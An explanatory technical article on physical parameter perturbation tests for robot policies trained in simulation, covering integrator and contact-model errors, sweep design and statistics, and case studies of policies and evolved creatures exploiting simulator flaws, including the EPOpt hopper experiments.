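# Physical parameter perturbation tests for robot policies that depend on simulator exploits

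## What a parameter perturbation test measures

A physical parameter perturbation test measures how well a robot controller trained in a computer simulation still does its task after the tester changes one property of the simulated world, such as the robot's mass or the floor's grip. Measurements at a series of values give a curve, and drops in the curve show which properties of the simulation the controller's success depends on.

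Controllers of this kind usually come from reinforcement learning, in which an optimizer adjusts a neural network by trial and error so that it collects more of a numerical reward. The trained network is the policy, a function that turns the robot's observations (such as joint angles or camera images) into actions (motor commands). Simulation makes the training practical. Collins, Brown and colleagues (2020) point out in *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* that no hardware can break in simulation and that many copies of a scene can run in parallel, potentially faster than real time. But simulators replace detailed models of complicated phenomena with faster, less accurate ones. Roboticists call the resulting mismatch with the real world the reality gap. It can make a sound policy fail on the real robot, or let a policy succeed in simulation only because the simulated physics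 is wrong. The perturbation test is one way to look for the second problem.

### How a simulator moves a robot

A simulator advances the robot in small time steps, typically a few thousandths of a second each. The *Simulation* chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research, describes each step. The program starts from the current joint positions and velocities, works out which bodies are touching, takes in the motor commands, and computes the acceleration of every joint. An integrator routine then uses these accelerations to move the robot and the clock forward by one step.

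The acceleration comes from the equation of motion in MuJoCo's *Computation*, written here with F for the contact forces after their conversion into forces on the joints:

M·a + c = τ + F

M is the inertia of the robot, a the acceleration, c the combined effect of gravity and rotation, and τ the forces from the motors plus passive forces such as damping. Once the program has a, the usual update over a step of length h is

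v(t+h) = v(t) + h·a(t)

q(t+h) = q(t) + h·v(t+h)

where v is velocity and q position. Both lines treat the acceleration as constant for the whole step. A real robot's acceleration keeps changing during that time, so each step carries a small error, and the errors need not cancel.

A mass on a spring shows how fast integration errors can add up. Explicit Euler, the crudest scheme, updates the position with the old velocity instead of the new one. The true energy is constant, but each step multiplies the computed energy by 1 + h²ω², where h is the time step in seconds and ω is the spring's natural frequency in radians per second. With h = 0.01 and ω = 10, the energy grows by 1% per step and reaches 2.7 times its starting value after one simulated second. MuJoCo leaves this scheme out because the update above is strictly better, but the better schemes can also fail. A complicated pendulum in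 the manual's example files diverges quickly under two of the available integrators and loses energy under another. In version 3.8.1, released on May 11, 2026, MuJoCo's developers restricted an earlier integration method that let energy grow because it held outside forces constant over the step. MuJoCo's change log also records a later fix after which spinning free bodies "no longer gain energy".

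Contact is harder still to compute, and simulators give different results for it. Collins and colleagues recorded a real six-joint arm doing ten simple tasks, then sent the same motor commands to five physics engines and scored each by the distance between simulated and recorded positions. On the fifth task, with default settings, four engines had errors of about 0.3. The fifth, PyBullet, had an error of 491, so something in the scene ended up hundreds of length units from its real position. After the researchers tuned the settings, PyBullet's error on that task fell to 0.05, the lowest of the five.

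Many uses of a simulator tolerate such errors. Optimization tolerates them less well because it changes the policy and scores it in the simulator an enormous number of times, with only the score to guide each update. If an odd leg twitch makes the integrator create energy that carries the robot further, the reward goes up and the next update strengthens the twitch, just as it would strengthen good footwork. The procedure doesn't distinguish between the two unless a designer adds a check.

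### Exploits and ordinary brittleness

A *simulator exploit* is behavior whose success depends on an error in the simulated physics, such as the jump that depends on integration error. *Ordinary brittleness* is the failure of physically possible behavior when conditions differ from those in training. Suppose a walking policy trained on a 12-kilogram robot times every step for that weight. It may fall over at 14 kilograms, but a real 12-kilogram robot could walk that way.

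The distinction affects which fixes will work. Engineers can often rescue a brittle policy by measuring the robot more accurately or by domain randomization, which draws simulator parameters at random during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of them. Better measurement does not help a policy that relies on an exploit, because no real robot will supply the missing energy. Yet both kinds of policy can produce the same result in a perturbation test, with high performance at the training value and a collapse on either side. The test directly measures a policy's dependence on a parameter, but a narrow peak alone does not show why the policy depends on it.

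### Mass, friction, damping and latency

Simulators expose two kinds of settings. A physical parameter represents a property of the world that someone could in principle measure. A solver parameter exists only to compute the physics, such as the length of the time step, the maximum number of contact solver iterations, or the tolerance at which the solver stops. Collins and colleagues tuned both kinds together, adjusting the time step along with masses and friction coefficients. That is reasonable for matching a recorded trajectory, but keeping them separate helps with diagnosis because solver parameters, such as the iteration count, have no counterpart in a real robot.

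*Mass* enters the equation of motion through M and, because of gravity, through c. A heavier robot accelerates less for the same motor force and needs more force to stand. A change in mass therefore disturbs jumps, fast swings, lifting and any gait whose timing depends on momentum. It has less effect on whether a foot slides on level ground, because the available friction and the sideways force the body needs grow in the same proportion.

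*Friction* limits the sideways force at a contact. In the simplest case, the limit is μ times the force pressing the surfaces together, where μ is the friction coefficient. In MuJoCo's description, μ is the slope at which a flat object begins to slip, which is 45 degrees at μ = 1 and about 27 degrees at μ = 0.5. Lower friction disturbs pushing off, turning, braking and holding an object by squeezing it. By default, according to MuJoCo's *Modeling* guide, a contact uses the larger of the two surfaces' coefficients. If a tester lowers the friction of the robot's feet from 1.0 to 0.3 but leaves the floor at 1.0, the contact's friction stays at 1.0 and the test produces a flat curve. "Friction" can also mean dry friction inside a joint, which the motor has to overcome before the joint moves, so testers should report which kind they varied.

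*Damping*, which is part of τ, is a force that opposes motion and grows with speed. In the simplest case it is −b·v for a coefficient b. More damping drains energy from swinging limbs and rapid reversals, and takes away the coasting that some efficient gaits use, but it barely affects slow movements. It can also affect numerical stability. The *Actuators* page in the documentation of mjlab, a robot-learning library that runs on MuJoCo, warns that one of the integrators handles damping in the joints more stably than damping in the motors. A collapse at high motor damping may therefore come from numerical instability in the simulation rather than from the policy.

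*Latency* is the delay between an observation and the moment the resulting action takes effect. It is a property of the control loop, not a term in the equation of motion. Part of the delay arises before the observation reaches the policy, and mjlab's *Observation History and Delay* mentions wireless and USB links, 30 Hz cameras and 100 Hz joint encoders as sources. The rest arises while the network computes its action and the command travels to the motor. The two parts are not interchangeable, because in mjlab's model of the second part the command arrives late but the motor's own fast control loop still uses up-to-date joint positions, as it does on a real robot.

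Delay hurts most where the system is unstable. The lean of a pole balanced upright grows exponentially, at a rate set by the square root of the ratio of gravity to the pole's length, so a short pole falls faster than a long one. During a delay of 40 milliseconds, the lean of a one-meter pole grows by about 13%, and that of a 25-centimeter pole by about 28%. The policy then responds to the earlier, smaller lean. Delay is most likely to affect balancing, catching and quick recovery from a push, while a slow reach toward a stationary object may not change at all.

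### Why contact stiffness is both physical and numerical

Contact stiffness is how strongly simulated surfaces push back when they overlap. MuJoCo deliberately allows some overlap because all real materials deform a little. Its designers consider soft contact more realistic than perfect rigidity, especially since robot builders tend to make feet and fingertips soft.

In MuJoCo the user sets two numbers for a contact, a time constant T (by default 0.02 seconds) and a damping ratio ζ (by default 1). They describe a virtual spring and damper between the surfaces. With r for the gap between the surfaces, negative when they overlap, the contact tries to produce the acceleration −b·v − k·r, where

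b = 2 / (w·T)

k = d(r) / (w²·T²·ζ²)

Here d(r) ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much force the contact can generate at a given overlap, and w is the value d reaches at a specified depth. The time constant T is roughly how long the contact takes to push the surfaces apart. Since k is proportional to 1/T², halving T makes the contact four times as stiff. A damping ratio of 1 gives no bounce, and smaller values give a springier surface.

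T has a physical reading. If d is constant, an object at rest under gravity g sinks in by

depth = g·(1 − d)·T²·ζ²

With d = 0.9 and the default settings, that comes to 0.39 millimeters, and doubling T to 0.04 seconds raises it to 1.6 millimeters. A rubber foot and a steel foot differ in this way, so a sweep over T tests a variation that exists in the real world.

T also has a lower limit set by the simulator's time step. It should be at least twice the time step, because a stiffer contact can make the simulation unstable, and MuJoCo enforces this limit unless the user switches the protection off. With a time step of 2 milliseconds, the smallest T is 4 milliseconds, which allows contacts 25 times as stiff as the default. With a time step of 10 milliseconds, the default T is already at the limit. In a sweep, MuJoCo replaces every requested value below the limit with the limit itself, so the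 curve there is flat regardless of the policy. The limit can also change between software versions. A new integrator, which MuJoCo's developers added in September 2026 and still describe as subject to change, accepts values of T down to about one time step (it compares T·ζ with the time step h), but it adds extra damping that grows as T shrinks toward the time step.

Contact softness is both a physical and a numerical setting in other simulators too. Rapier's *Integration parameters* page lists it among the numerical settings and warns of jitter when contacts are too rigid. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* explains that a shorter time constant makes contact stiffer but the numerical problem worse-behaved. Converting between simulators can also change what a value means. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* notes, a contact stiffness or damping of zero makes the solver use MuJoCo's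 defaults, so a sweep that ends at zero returns to the standard floor at its last point.

Doubling a box's mass in MuJoCo also doubles its contact stiffness in newtons per meter. The formula for resting depth doesn't include mass, so the heavier box sinks exactly as far, and the contact must push back twice as hard at that depth. Strapping a battery to a real robot adds mass without stiffening its contacts in this way.

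### Running the test

The tester first freezes the policy's weights at their values from the end of training, along with anything else that adapts, including the running averages that many training programs use to rescale observations. Otherwise the policy would change slightly between the first parameter value tested and the last.

The test varies each parameter around a nominal value, which is the simulator's default and usually the value used in training. A sensible range covers the uncertainty about the real robot's value. Weighing the robot gives its mass to within a percent or two, but the friction between a rubber foot and an unknown floor might be off by a factor of two. Collins and colleagues varied masses by 30% either way and sideways friction from nearly zero to 1.25. They note that people usually pick such ranges by hand, as plausible values for the world at large, and that these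 may not fit the particular robot. Extending the range somewhat past the uncertainty is useful because, if performance never drops, the test doesn't show where the policy starts to fail.

At each parameter value, the tester runs a batch of rollouts. A rollout is one run from a starting state to the end of the episode, with the policy choosing its actions afresh. The batches should use the same random seeds, so that rollout 7 begins from the same pose and meets the same sensor noise at every friction value. This is possible in MuJoCo because its simulations are deterministic. In many systems, however, tiny differences grow exponentially as the simulation runs, so two rollouts that begin identically can soon follow quite different paths. Shared seeds therefore remove only some of the noise from a comparison, and the tester needs more rollouts to reduce the rest.

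The success rate measured in a perturbation test becomes more precise with more rollouts. If a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 rollouts, its estimated success rate is 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or 6.7 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either side would extend past 100%, so the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for rates near 0% or 100%, is a better choice. It gives a 95% range of about 70% to 97%, so the policy could fail in nearly a third of rollouts or almost never. With 180 successes in 200 rollouts, the range narrows to between 85% and 93%.

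Shared seeds help a little because the tester can count how many rollouts switched. If six seeds turn from success to failure at the new value and none go the other way, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for four seeds. In that case, with 20 rollouts, a fall from 18 successes to 12 is fair evidence that the parameter matters, but a fall from 18 to 14 is not.

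The results form a sweep, and the curve they trace is the sensitivity profile. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a convenient notation for its height. They write J(π, p) for the expected total reward of policy π in a world with dynamics p, where later rewards count for less:

J(π, p) = E[ Σ γᵗ·r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

In this formula, r is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In a sweep, π stays fixed and only one dynamics parameter θ varies, so the profile is J(π, θ) plotted against θ. A plain success rate can replace the reward and is often easier to interpret.

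The profile can be summarized in one number, the width of the interval around the nominal value where performance stays above a stated share of nominal performance. In an invented example, success is 90% at a nominal friction of 0.8 and the stated share is 80%, so the threshold is 72%. Success is 30% at friction 0.4, 75% at 0.6, 88% at 1.0 and 70% at 1.2. Straight lines between the points cross the threshold at about 0.59 and 1.18, for a width of 0.59, or 74% of the nominal value. The share needs to be stated because the width depends on it. Error in the nominal measurement also carries over to the threshold. If the 90% came from 20 rollouts, the true threshold could be anywhere from 56% to 78%. The measure makes sense only when a score of zero means total failure. If the reward includes a constant bonus for every second upright, it can stay above 80% of nominal while the robot just stands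 still.

Two confounds turn up often enough to check every time.

- **Delays in steps.** mjlab rounds delays to whole physics steps, and Newton stores them as a number of steps as well. Two steps at 500 steps per second is 4 milliseconds. If the tester later moves to 200 steps per second to study the effect of the time step, the same setting means 10 milliseconds, and latency has changed along with it. The policy usually runs more slowly than the physics, which invites a further mistake. In Menlo's *Simulation Training Environment*, which the company uses for its Asimov walking robot, physics runs at 200 Hz and the policy at 50 Hz, so a delay of "one step" is 5 or 20 milliseconds depending on whose step it is.
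- **Motors at their limit.** Simulators clip motor forces at a maximum, as real motors do. Holding 5 kilograms half a meter from a joint takes 24.5 newton-meters. If the motor's limit is 25, the arm sags at any load above 5.1 kilograms, whatever the policy commands. The profile then shows a cliff 2% above nominal that belongs to the motor. Logging how often the motors hit their limits exposes this, and so does a second sweep with the limits raised.

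### Changing more than one parameter

The tests described so far change one parameter and leave the rest at their nominal values. This approach needs few settings (35 for five parameters at seven values each) and shows which parameter caused a drop in performance, but it misses interactions between parameters. A policy may have a wide profile for both floor friction and command delay when each is tested separately, yet fall when a slippery floor and a late command occur together because it can no longer correct a slip in time.

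A grid tests every combination of the chosen parameter values. The same five parameters at seven values each make 16,807 settings, or about 3.4 million rollouts at 200 per setting. Grids over two parameters are sensible, but a full grid over every simulator parameter is infeasible. Collins and colleagues, for example, had 57 adjustable settings in their larger experiments. A grid can also miss a narrow failure between two of its points, especially for delay and contact stiffness, where behavior may change abruptly.

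Worst-case search looks for the setting within the allowed range that makes J(π, θ) smallest, instead of mapping the whole space. An optimizer can do the search, so the computation no longer multiplies with every extra parameter. But no finite search proves that nothing worse exists. Kim and Sreenath raise this objection to methods that evaluate a limited set of candidate worlds, since the worst case may lie between them. They add that relying on extreme samples can make training unstable or overcautious. Their own training method considers every set of dynamics within a fixed statistical distance of the nominal one. This includes worlds that match no single value of mass or friction, so a low score there shows that the policy has a weakness but not which parameter causes it.

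The worst result in a search may also be due to chance. Suppose a search tries 100 settings with 20 rollouts each, and the true success rate is 90% at every setting. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one setting will show 14 successes or fewer, and the search will report that setting as the policy's weak point. Rerunning it with many more seeds, all of them new, is the only way to find out whether the weakness is real.

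## Two known exploits and what exposed them

Two well-documented exploits show what a perturbation test should detect. In the first, simulated creatures gained energy from errors in a physics engine. In the second, walking policies stayed upright when a neural network predicted the robot's motion, but fell every time in a physics engine.

### Creatures that moved on free energy

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of evolutionary algorithms that surprised the people running them. An evolutionary algorithm copies candidate designs with small random changes, scores each one with a formula called the fitness function, and uses the highest-scoring designs to produce the next generation. Only the score guides the search, as in reinforcement learning.

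Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that drove their joints. His physics program at first used a simple Euler integration method, which worked well for ordinary movement but could accumulate errors in fast movement. Some of his swimming creatures evolved a rapid twitch in small body parts, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. If Sims used the same explicit scheme as the spring example in the previous section, that example may explain why a fast twitch helped. A spring oscillating five times as fast would gain 25% in energy per step instead of 1%.

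Some of Sims's jumping creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. After patches closed these loopholes, evolution produced ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Lehman and colleagues don't say what the patches changed.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, the simulator set its time step by a rule of thumb, which estimated that robots with more cells would be less stable and gave them shorter steps. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, so their time steps were long. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could move into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then applied an upward force to correct the overlap. This force gave the robot energy it had not produced itself, and the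 robot vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

The researchers removed the exploit by increasing the damping at ground contact, raising the minimum size of a robot, and adjusting the time step calculation to reduce ground penetration. Lehman and colleagues describe these changes as a single patch, so their account doesn't show which one removed the exploit, or whether one would have been enough. They don't report testing any of the three over a range of values.

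A sweep over the time step could have shown whether the drift was an artifact of the solver. A tester would rerun one of the vibrating robots unchanged, shortening the time step and keeping all other settings fixed. If the drift slowed toward zero as the step shrank, it would be an artifact. A sweep over body size would be much harder to interpret, because the simulator tied the time step to the number of cells. Adding cells would make the robot larger and the physics more precise at the same time, and either change could slow the robot down.

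An exploit doesn't always cause a sharp drop in score when a physical parameter changes. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost immediately got nearly perfect results, even for heavy bombers. The software had learned to apply a braking force so large that the number overflowed and sometimes rolled over to zero, which the simulation scored as a gentle landing. Scores might have barely changed across a sweep of aircraft mass, which would normally count as a sign of robustness. Feldt became suspicious because the problem was supposed to be hard.

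Other creatures in the collection exploited the fitness function while the physics was sound. When Sims rewarded average ground speed, he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. A real body of that shape would also fall over, whatever its mass, so changing the mass would not have exposed the problem.

### A walking robot inside a neural network

The simulators in these cases calculated motion from equations. A learned simulator, also called a world model, replaces the equations with a neural network trained on recorded motion. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) built one in *Robotic World Model* for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints. The network predicts the robot's next state from the last 32 states and motor commands, 50 times per simulated second. The program feeds each prediction back into the network to generate the next one. Each policy update uses 100 steps, or two seconds,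 of this predicted motion, which researchers call imagined motion.

With this approach, Li and colleagues trained policies that reliably followed speed commands on a real ANYmal D and a real Unitree G1 humanoid, but they also saw policies exploit errors in the network. Early in training, the predicted reward rose above the true reward because the policy favored states where the predictions were slightly too optimistic. When the network and policy continued learning together from new experience, overoptimistic behavior caused more than 20 collisions on average in simulation. Li and colleagues gave these collisions as a reason not to attempt that kind of learning on a real robot.

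Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt the network on a 2017 laptop and confirmed that the copy matched the released code's outputs, losses and gradients exactly. Singh then trained the rebuilt simulators on the only recording the original researchers had released. It contains ten episodes, totaling 200 seconds, of simulated trotting on flat ground, and the robot never falls. The training portion held 7,991 steps of motion, about 0.13% of the 6 million used to train the original.

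Policies from three of these rebuilt simulators seemed to walk without trouble in imagination, falling in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes (about one fall), but they fell in all 80 episodes in a separate physics model.

Singh traced the difference partly to the missing falls. A separate part of the network predicts when an episode should end, and the robot counts as fallen in imagination only if this part predicts a fall. The recording contained no falls for it to learn from, so a policy could adopt a posture that would topple the robot and lose no reward. When Singh gave the simulators the true motion leading up to falls in the physics model, they predicted a fall within 0.2 seconds in only 0 to 12% of cases.

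The simulator's missed falls cannot fully explain the failures. The released simulator also missed all eight such falls of its own policy, yet that policy fell in only 10% of episodes in the same trial. The failed policies had also moved much further from the recorded motion. Their imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the original researchers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the released simulator. Only 12.8% of the speed commands used in policy training were close to one in the recording.

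The rebuilt simulators also lacked a safeguard found in the released version, which makes five predictions at each step and lowers the reward when they disagree. This discourages the policy from entering unfamiliar states. When Singh added the safeguard to a rebuilt simulator and trained two policies in it, one stood still and the other fell in every episode. These failures occurred in Singh's rebuilds, which used far less data than the original. Li and colleagues explicitly trained their network to predict falls and pretrained it on motion from varied dynamics.

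### Changing the whole simulator

Singh built the separate physics model by hand in MuJoCo, starting from the manufacturer's description of the robot. The model has a free-floating trunk, 12 hinge joints and simple collision shapes, and weighs 57.03 kilograms. Physics runs at 200 Hz and the policy at 50 Hz. The motors are position controllers with a delay of 20 milliseconds, fitted to the torques in the recording.

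Four constants came from a calibration over 108 combinations:

- **Friction** is 0.6.
- **The contact time constant** is 0.01 seconds, half MuJoCo's default, so contacts are four times as stiff. With a 5-millisecond time step it is also the lowest value MuJoCo normally accepts. A sweep toward stiffer contact would therefore need a shorter time step.
- **Joint armature**, the extra inertia that a motor's spinning parts add to a joint, is 0.02 kg·m².
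- **Joint damping** is 0, so a tester would have to vary it by fixed amounts instead of percentages. The motor controllers supply their own damping.

Switching simulators, rather than sweeping these constants, exposed the exploit. Singh varied the constants only during calibration, to match the recorded motion, before any policy existed. They stayed fixed during the policy tests, and Singh reports no sweep over any of them. Singh later varied the physics in half of the episodes of a new dataset, but used that data to train more learned simulators.

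The result would mean little if no policy could walk in the new simulator, so Singh first required the original researchers' own policy to pass. It fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. The simulator is still only an approximation, and Singh ran no tests on hardware. When Singh replayed recorded commands in the simulator, it predicted the robot's motion well for about half a second, but after two seconds its error was larger than the error from simply assuming no change.

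Short training may also explain some of the falls. The failed policies had received only 500 updates, and in a later test, two policies trained in the released simulator for the same number of updates fell in 37% of episodes on average. Still, the failed policies fell every time, and their simulators could rarely predict a fall from accurate data. Together, these results are good evidence of an exploit. Sweeping friction, contact stiffness and armature over plausible ranges in the physics model would have strengthened the case if the policies had kept falling, because an unlucky choice of one constant would then be an unlikely cause.

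Counting falls can also miss failures. Two heavily compressed copies of the released simulator produced policies that stood still and never fell. Ranked by training reward, these copies came third and fourth out of nine simulators. Singh then introduced a walking score based on how well the robot follows its speed command. Standing still scores 0.069, and the original researchers' policy scores 0.942.

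### When there is no friction setting

A tester could not sweep friction or mass inside the learned simulator, because the network has no input that sets friction, mass or damping. Its inputs are the robot's speed and orientation, the angle, speed and torque of each joint, and the motor commands. The effects of friction, mass and damping are spread through the network's weights, so a tester cannot change one without disturbing the others.

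The 32-step history might carry some information about friction, since a robot on a slippery floor moves differently under the same commands. A tester could start the simulator from motion recorded on such a floor, but after 0.64 seconds of imagined motion, the history would contain only the network's own predictions.

Latency is easier to vary because it lies outside the network, so the program can delay each command before passing it in. But the tester first needs to check the existing timing. Singh found that the released evaluation code already fed every command one step late by mistake, and that this 20-millisecond delay raised the released simulator's one-step prediction error by 55%.

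Retraining the network on data from a different floor would change the simulated friction, but it could also change much else. Singh briefly trained copies of the released simulator further on data from the MuJoCo model, then trained policies inside 18 of them. All 18 copies predicted motion better than the released simulator one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. At the original learning rate, 20 training steps were enough to cause failure. Because retraining can have such large side effects, a difference between two retrained simulators could not safely be attributed to friction.

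An alternative is to take a policy that already works, run it in the learned simulator, and compare the result with physics. Singh did this with the original researchers' policy in 19 simulators. The simulators where the policy followed its speed commands best also tended to produce the best walking policies, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. This was a secondary result, and all 19 simulators were derived from the released one, so the test may mainly measure how far each had moved from it. The test also requires a working policy, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

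Learned simulators for manipulation have similar problems. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that false predictions can lead policies to exploit the simulator's errors instead of learning actions that work on a real robot. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) describes a policy whose actions fail to pick up and empty a cup in a physics simulator, although the learned simulator predicts that they succeed. Training could reward such an error, but the example doesn't show a policy that learned to seek it out. For these reasons, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether a learned simulator ranks policies correctly as well as whether its predictions look realistic.

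*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this idea into a definition. In the notation of the previous section, two sets of dynamics p and p′ are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J(π, p) > J(π′, p) and J(π′, p′) > J(π, p′)

The two simulators rank the policies in opposite orders. The paper proves that, for tasks with finitely many states and actions, such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The exceptions are when both simulators rank all the policies identically or when a simulator gives every policy the same score. The proof does not establish how large a reversal will be or whether training will lead to it.

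Singh's results resemble such a reversal but do not quite meet the definition, which requires both policies to be scored in the same simulator. The three failed policies had imagined returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, compared with 2.07 for the much better policy from the released simulator, but each policy was scored in the simulator it was trained in.

The definition also covers cases that aren't simulator exploits. If one walking policy does better at a friction of 0.6 and another does better at 0.8, their sensitivity profiles cross, so the two settings count as exploitable, even though real floors can have either friction.

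## The simulated hopper: sweeping mass and friction

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) found crossing profiles in an early mass sweep of neural network policies. In *EPOpt*, they trained three policies to control the same simulated one-legged robot, changing its torso mass for each policy, then tested every policy across a range of masses. Each policy hopped well only close to its own training mass.

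### The robot and its reward

The hopper is a flat, two-dimensional figure in MuJoCo with four body parts and three joints. Its policy reads 12 numbers describing the robot's positions and velocities, and sets the torque at each joint. The goal is to hop forward as fast as possible. The reward at each step is

r = v − 0.001·‖a‖² + 1

where v is forward speed, ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared motor commands, and the final 1 is a bonus for staying up. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the torso drops too low or tips too far.

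A hopper that stands still for a whole episode scores about 1,000 from the bonus alone. Rajeswaran and colleagues treat a score above 2,500 as a rough sign that the hopper moved forward throughout the episode without falling. A hopper that scores 400 almost certainly fell within about the first 400 steps, because the bonus would otherwise have raised its score further.

### Three narrow profiles

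The three policies were trained at torso masses of 3, 6 and 9 (presumably kilograms). Each was a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained for 150 updates of 240 rollouts, or 36,000 rollouts in all. The training algorithm, TRPO, limits how far a single update can change the policy.

Each of the three policies became unstable even slightly away from its training mass, and the hopper fell over when it tried to move forward. An unlucky training run is unlikely to explain this, because it happened with all three. However, the bands on the published curves show the spread of returns between episodes, not between training runs, so they don't show how much the width of a profile would change after retraining at the same mass.

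A physically possible hop could easily depend this closely on mass. Suppose the leg pushes down with a constant force of 2.5 times the robot's weight, so the body accelerates upward at 1.5 times gravity. If the robot becomes 10% heavier and the leg pushes equally hard for the same time, the acceleration drops to 1.27 times gravity. The robot then leaves the ground 15% more slowly, spends 15% less time in the air, and rises 28% less. A policy that swings the leg forward on the old schedule will land badly. The hopper's policy receives readings from its joints and could learn to adjust, but training at one mass does little to encourage this.

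### Training on the worst tenth

Rajeswaran and colleagues ran this sweep to test a training method called Ensemble Policy Optimization, or EPOpt, which trains on many versions of the robot and concentrates on those the current policy handles worst. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw 240 sets of physical parameters at random from a chosen distribution.
2. Run one rollout with each set.
3. Keep the fraction ε of rollouts with the lowest returns. With ε = 0.1, that is 24 rollouts.
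4. Update the policy using only those rollouts.

In the notation used earlier, the method tries to maximize

E[ J(π, p) | J(π, p) ≤ y ]

where y is the return that a fraction ε of the sampled worlds fall below. Statisticians call this quantity the conditional value at risk. Setting ε = 1 keeps every rollout, which is ordinary domain randomization. A small ε from the start made learning unstable, probably because the policy saw too few good hops to build on, so training began with ε = 1 and switched later.

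For the comparison with the three single-mass policies, the researchers drew torso masses from a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and set ε to 0.1. The resulting policy succeeded at almost every mass tested, with almost no loss of performance at any of them.

A second set of experiments varied four parameters together on the hopper and on the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner with six motorized joints. *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (Narayanaswami, Sudarsanam and Ravindran, 2019) describes the parameter distributions as normal curves cut off at both ends.

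| Parameter | Hopper: mean (range) | Half-cheetah: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Torso mass | 6.0 (3.0–9.0) | 6.0 (3.0–9.0) |
| Ground friction | 2.0 (1.5–2.5) | 0.5 (0.3–0.7) |
| Joint damping | 2.5 (1.0–4.0) | 1.5 (0.5–2.5) |
| Armature | 1.0 (0.5–1.5) | 0.125 (0.05–0.2) |

Rajeswaran and colleagues then drew heat maps of performance over combinations of mass and friction, the two parameters with the most pronounced effect on the hopper. They compared a policy trained only at the mean values with policies trained at ε = 1 and ε = 0.1. The ε = 0.1 policy did well over the widest area, and the ε = 0.1 policy for the half-cheetah also did well across its map. Friction mattered this much on the hopper even though its training range extended only 25% either side of the mean, compared with 50% or more for the other parameters.

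In another test, training varied friction, damping and armature but kept the torso mass at 6. The policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when training varied mass too. So a wide mass profile doesn't prove that the policy trained on different masses. The policy may have coped partly because training varied armature, which adds inertia at the joints and therefore changes M in the equation of motion, as mass does.

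### What different settings of epsilon do

To choose ε, the researchers trained hopper policies at several settings and tested each on a grid of parameter values. These are percentiles of the returns:

| Training | 5th | 10th | 25th | Median | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean values only | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 | 3,272 |
| ε = 1 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 | 3,604 |
| ε = 0.5 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 | 3,567 |
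| ε = 0.2 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 | 3,483 |
| ε = 0.1 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 | 3,396 |
| ε = 0.05 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 | 3,083 |

The policy trained at the mean values reached the 2,500 mark in fewer than half of the results. Ordinary randomization raised that share to between half and three-quarters, and ε = 0.1 raised it to between 90% and 95%, though with a median about 5% lower than ordinary randomization's. At ε = 0.05, where each update uses only 12 rollouts, the median fell by about another 11% and the 10th percentile was also lower than at ε = 0.1.

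The mean returns in the same results are harder to interpret. For ε = 1, the reported mean is 3,224. Given the reported percentiles, the mean could be that high only if the best tenth of results averaged over 5,100, although the 90th percentile is just 3,604. The percentiles and means may come from different data, so the comparison above uses medians.

Later work found that the benefit of worst-case training was less general. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tested policies on six simulated tasks, both within and outside the parameter ranges used in training. Standard algorithms trained on varied environments generalized better overall than EPOpt. EPOpt helped only when combined with PPO, a widely used relative of TRPO, on tasks with continuous actions and with one of two network designs. The hopper and half-cheetah have continuous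 actions, so these results are compatible with the earlier ones, but they suggest that the gain depends on details of the training setup.

EPOpt is also wasteful, since it discards 90% of its rollouts at ε = 0.1. Narayanaswami and colleagues reduced the waste by using a few rollouts to fit a curve of return against the physical parameters, then running more where the curve predicted low returns. The hopper remained stable across the mass range with 60 rollouts per update instead of 240, but had one unstable region with 30.

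A tester could use the same approach to search for a frozen policy's weak points. A fourth-degree polynomial in five parameters has 126 coefficients, far fewer than the 16,807 settings in the grid described earlier. But a smooth polynomial could miss a sharp drop in performance over a narrow range of settings, and its predictions can be badly wrong. In one hopper experiment, a rollout predicted to be in the worst tenth was actually near the 98th percentile.

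### Did the hopper exploit the simulator?

Rajeswaran and colleagues did not find the narrow profiles surprising, because deep networks are "remarkably proficient at exploiting any systematic regularities in a simulator". Such a regularity need not be a flaw in MuJoCo. A torso mass that is always 6 is a regularity, and a real robot's torso mass would also stay the same from one hop to the next. The sweep shows that each policy relied on its training mass, but not that a real hopper of that mass would be unable to move the same way. A sweep over the time step at a fixed mass could have tested for an error in the physics, but Rajeswaran and colleagues report no test of solver parameters.

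The returns are some indirect evidence against an exploit tied to one mass. If a single-mass policy owed its speed to a simulator error that occurred only near its training mass, it should have clearly outscored a policy that had to work at every mass. But the EPOpt policy scored almost as well. This makes ordinary brittleness the more likely explanation for the narrow peaks. It doesn't rule out an error present at every mass, which could help both kinds of policy and leave the EPOpt policy's profile wide.

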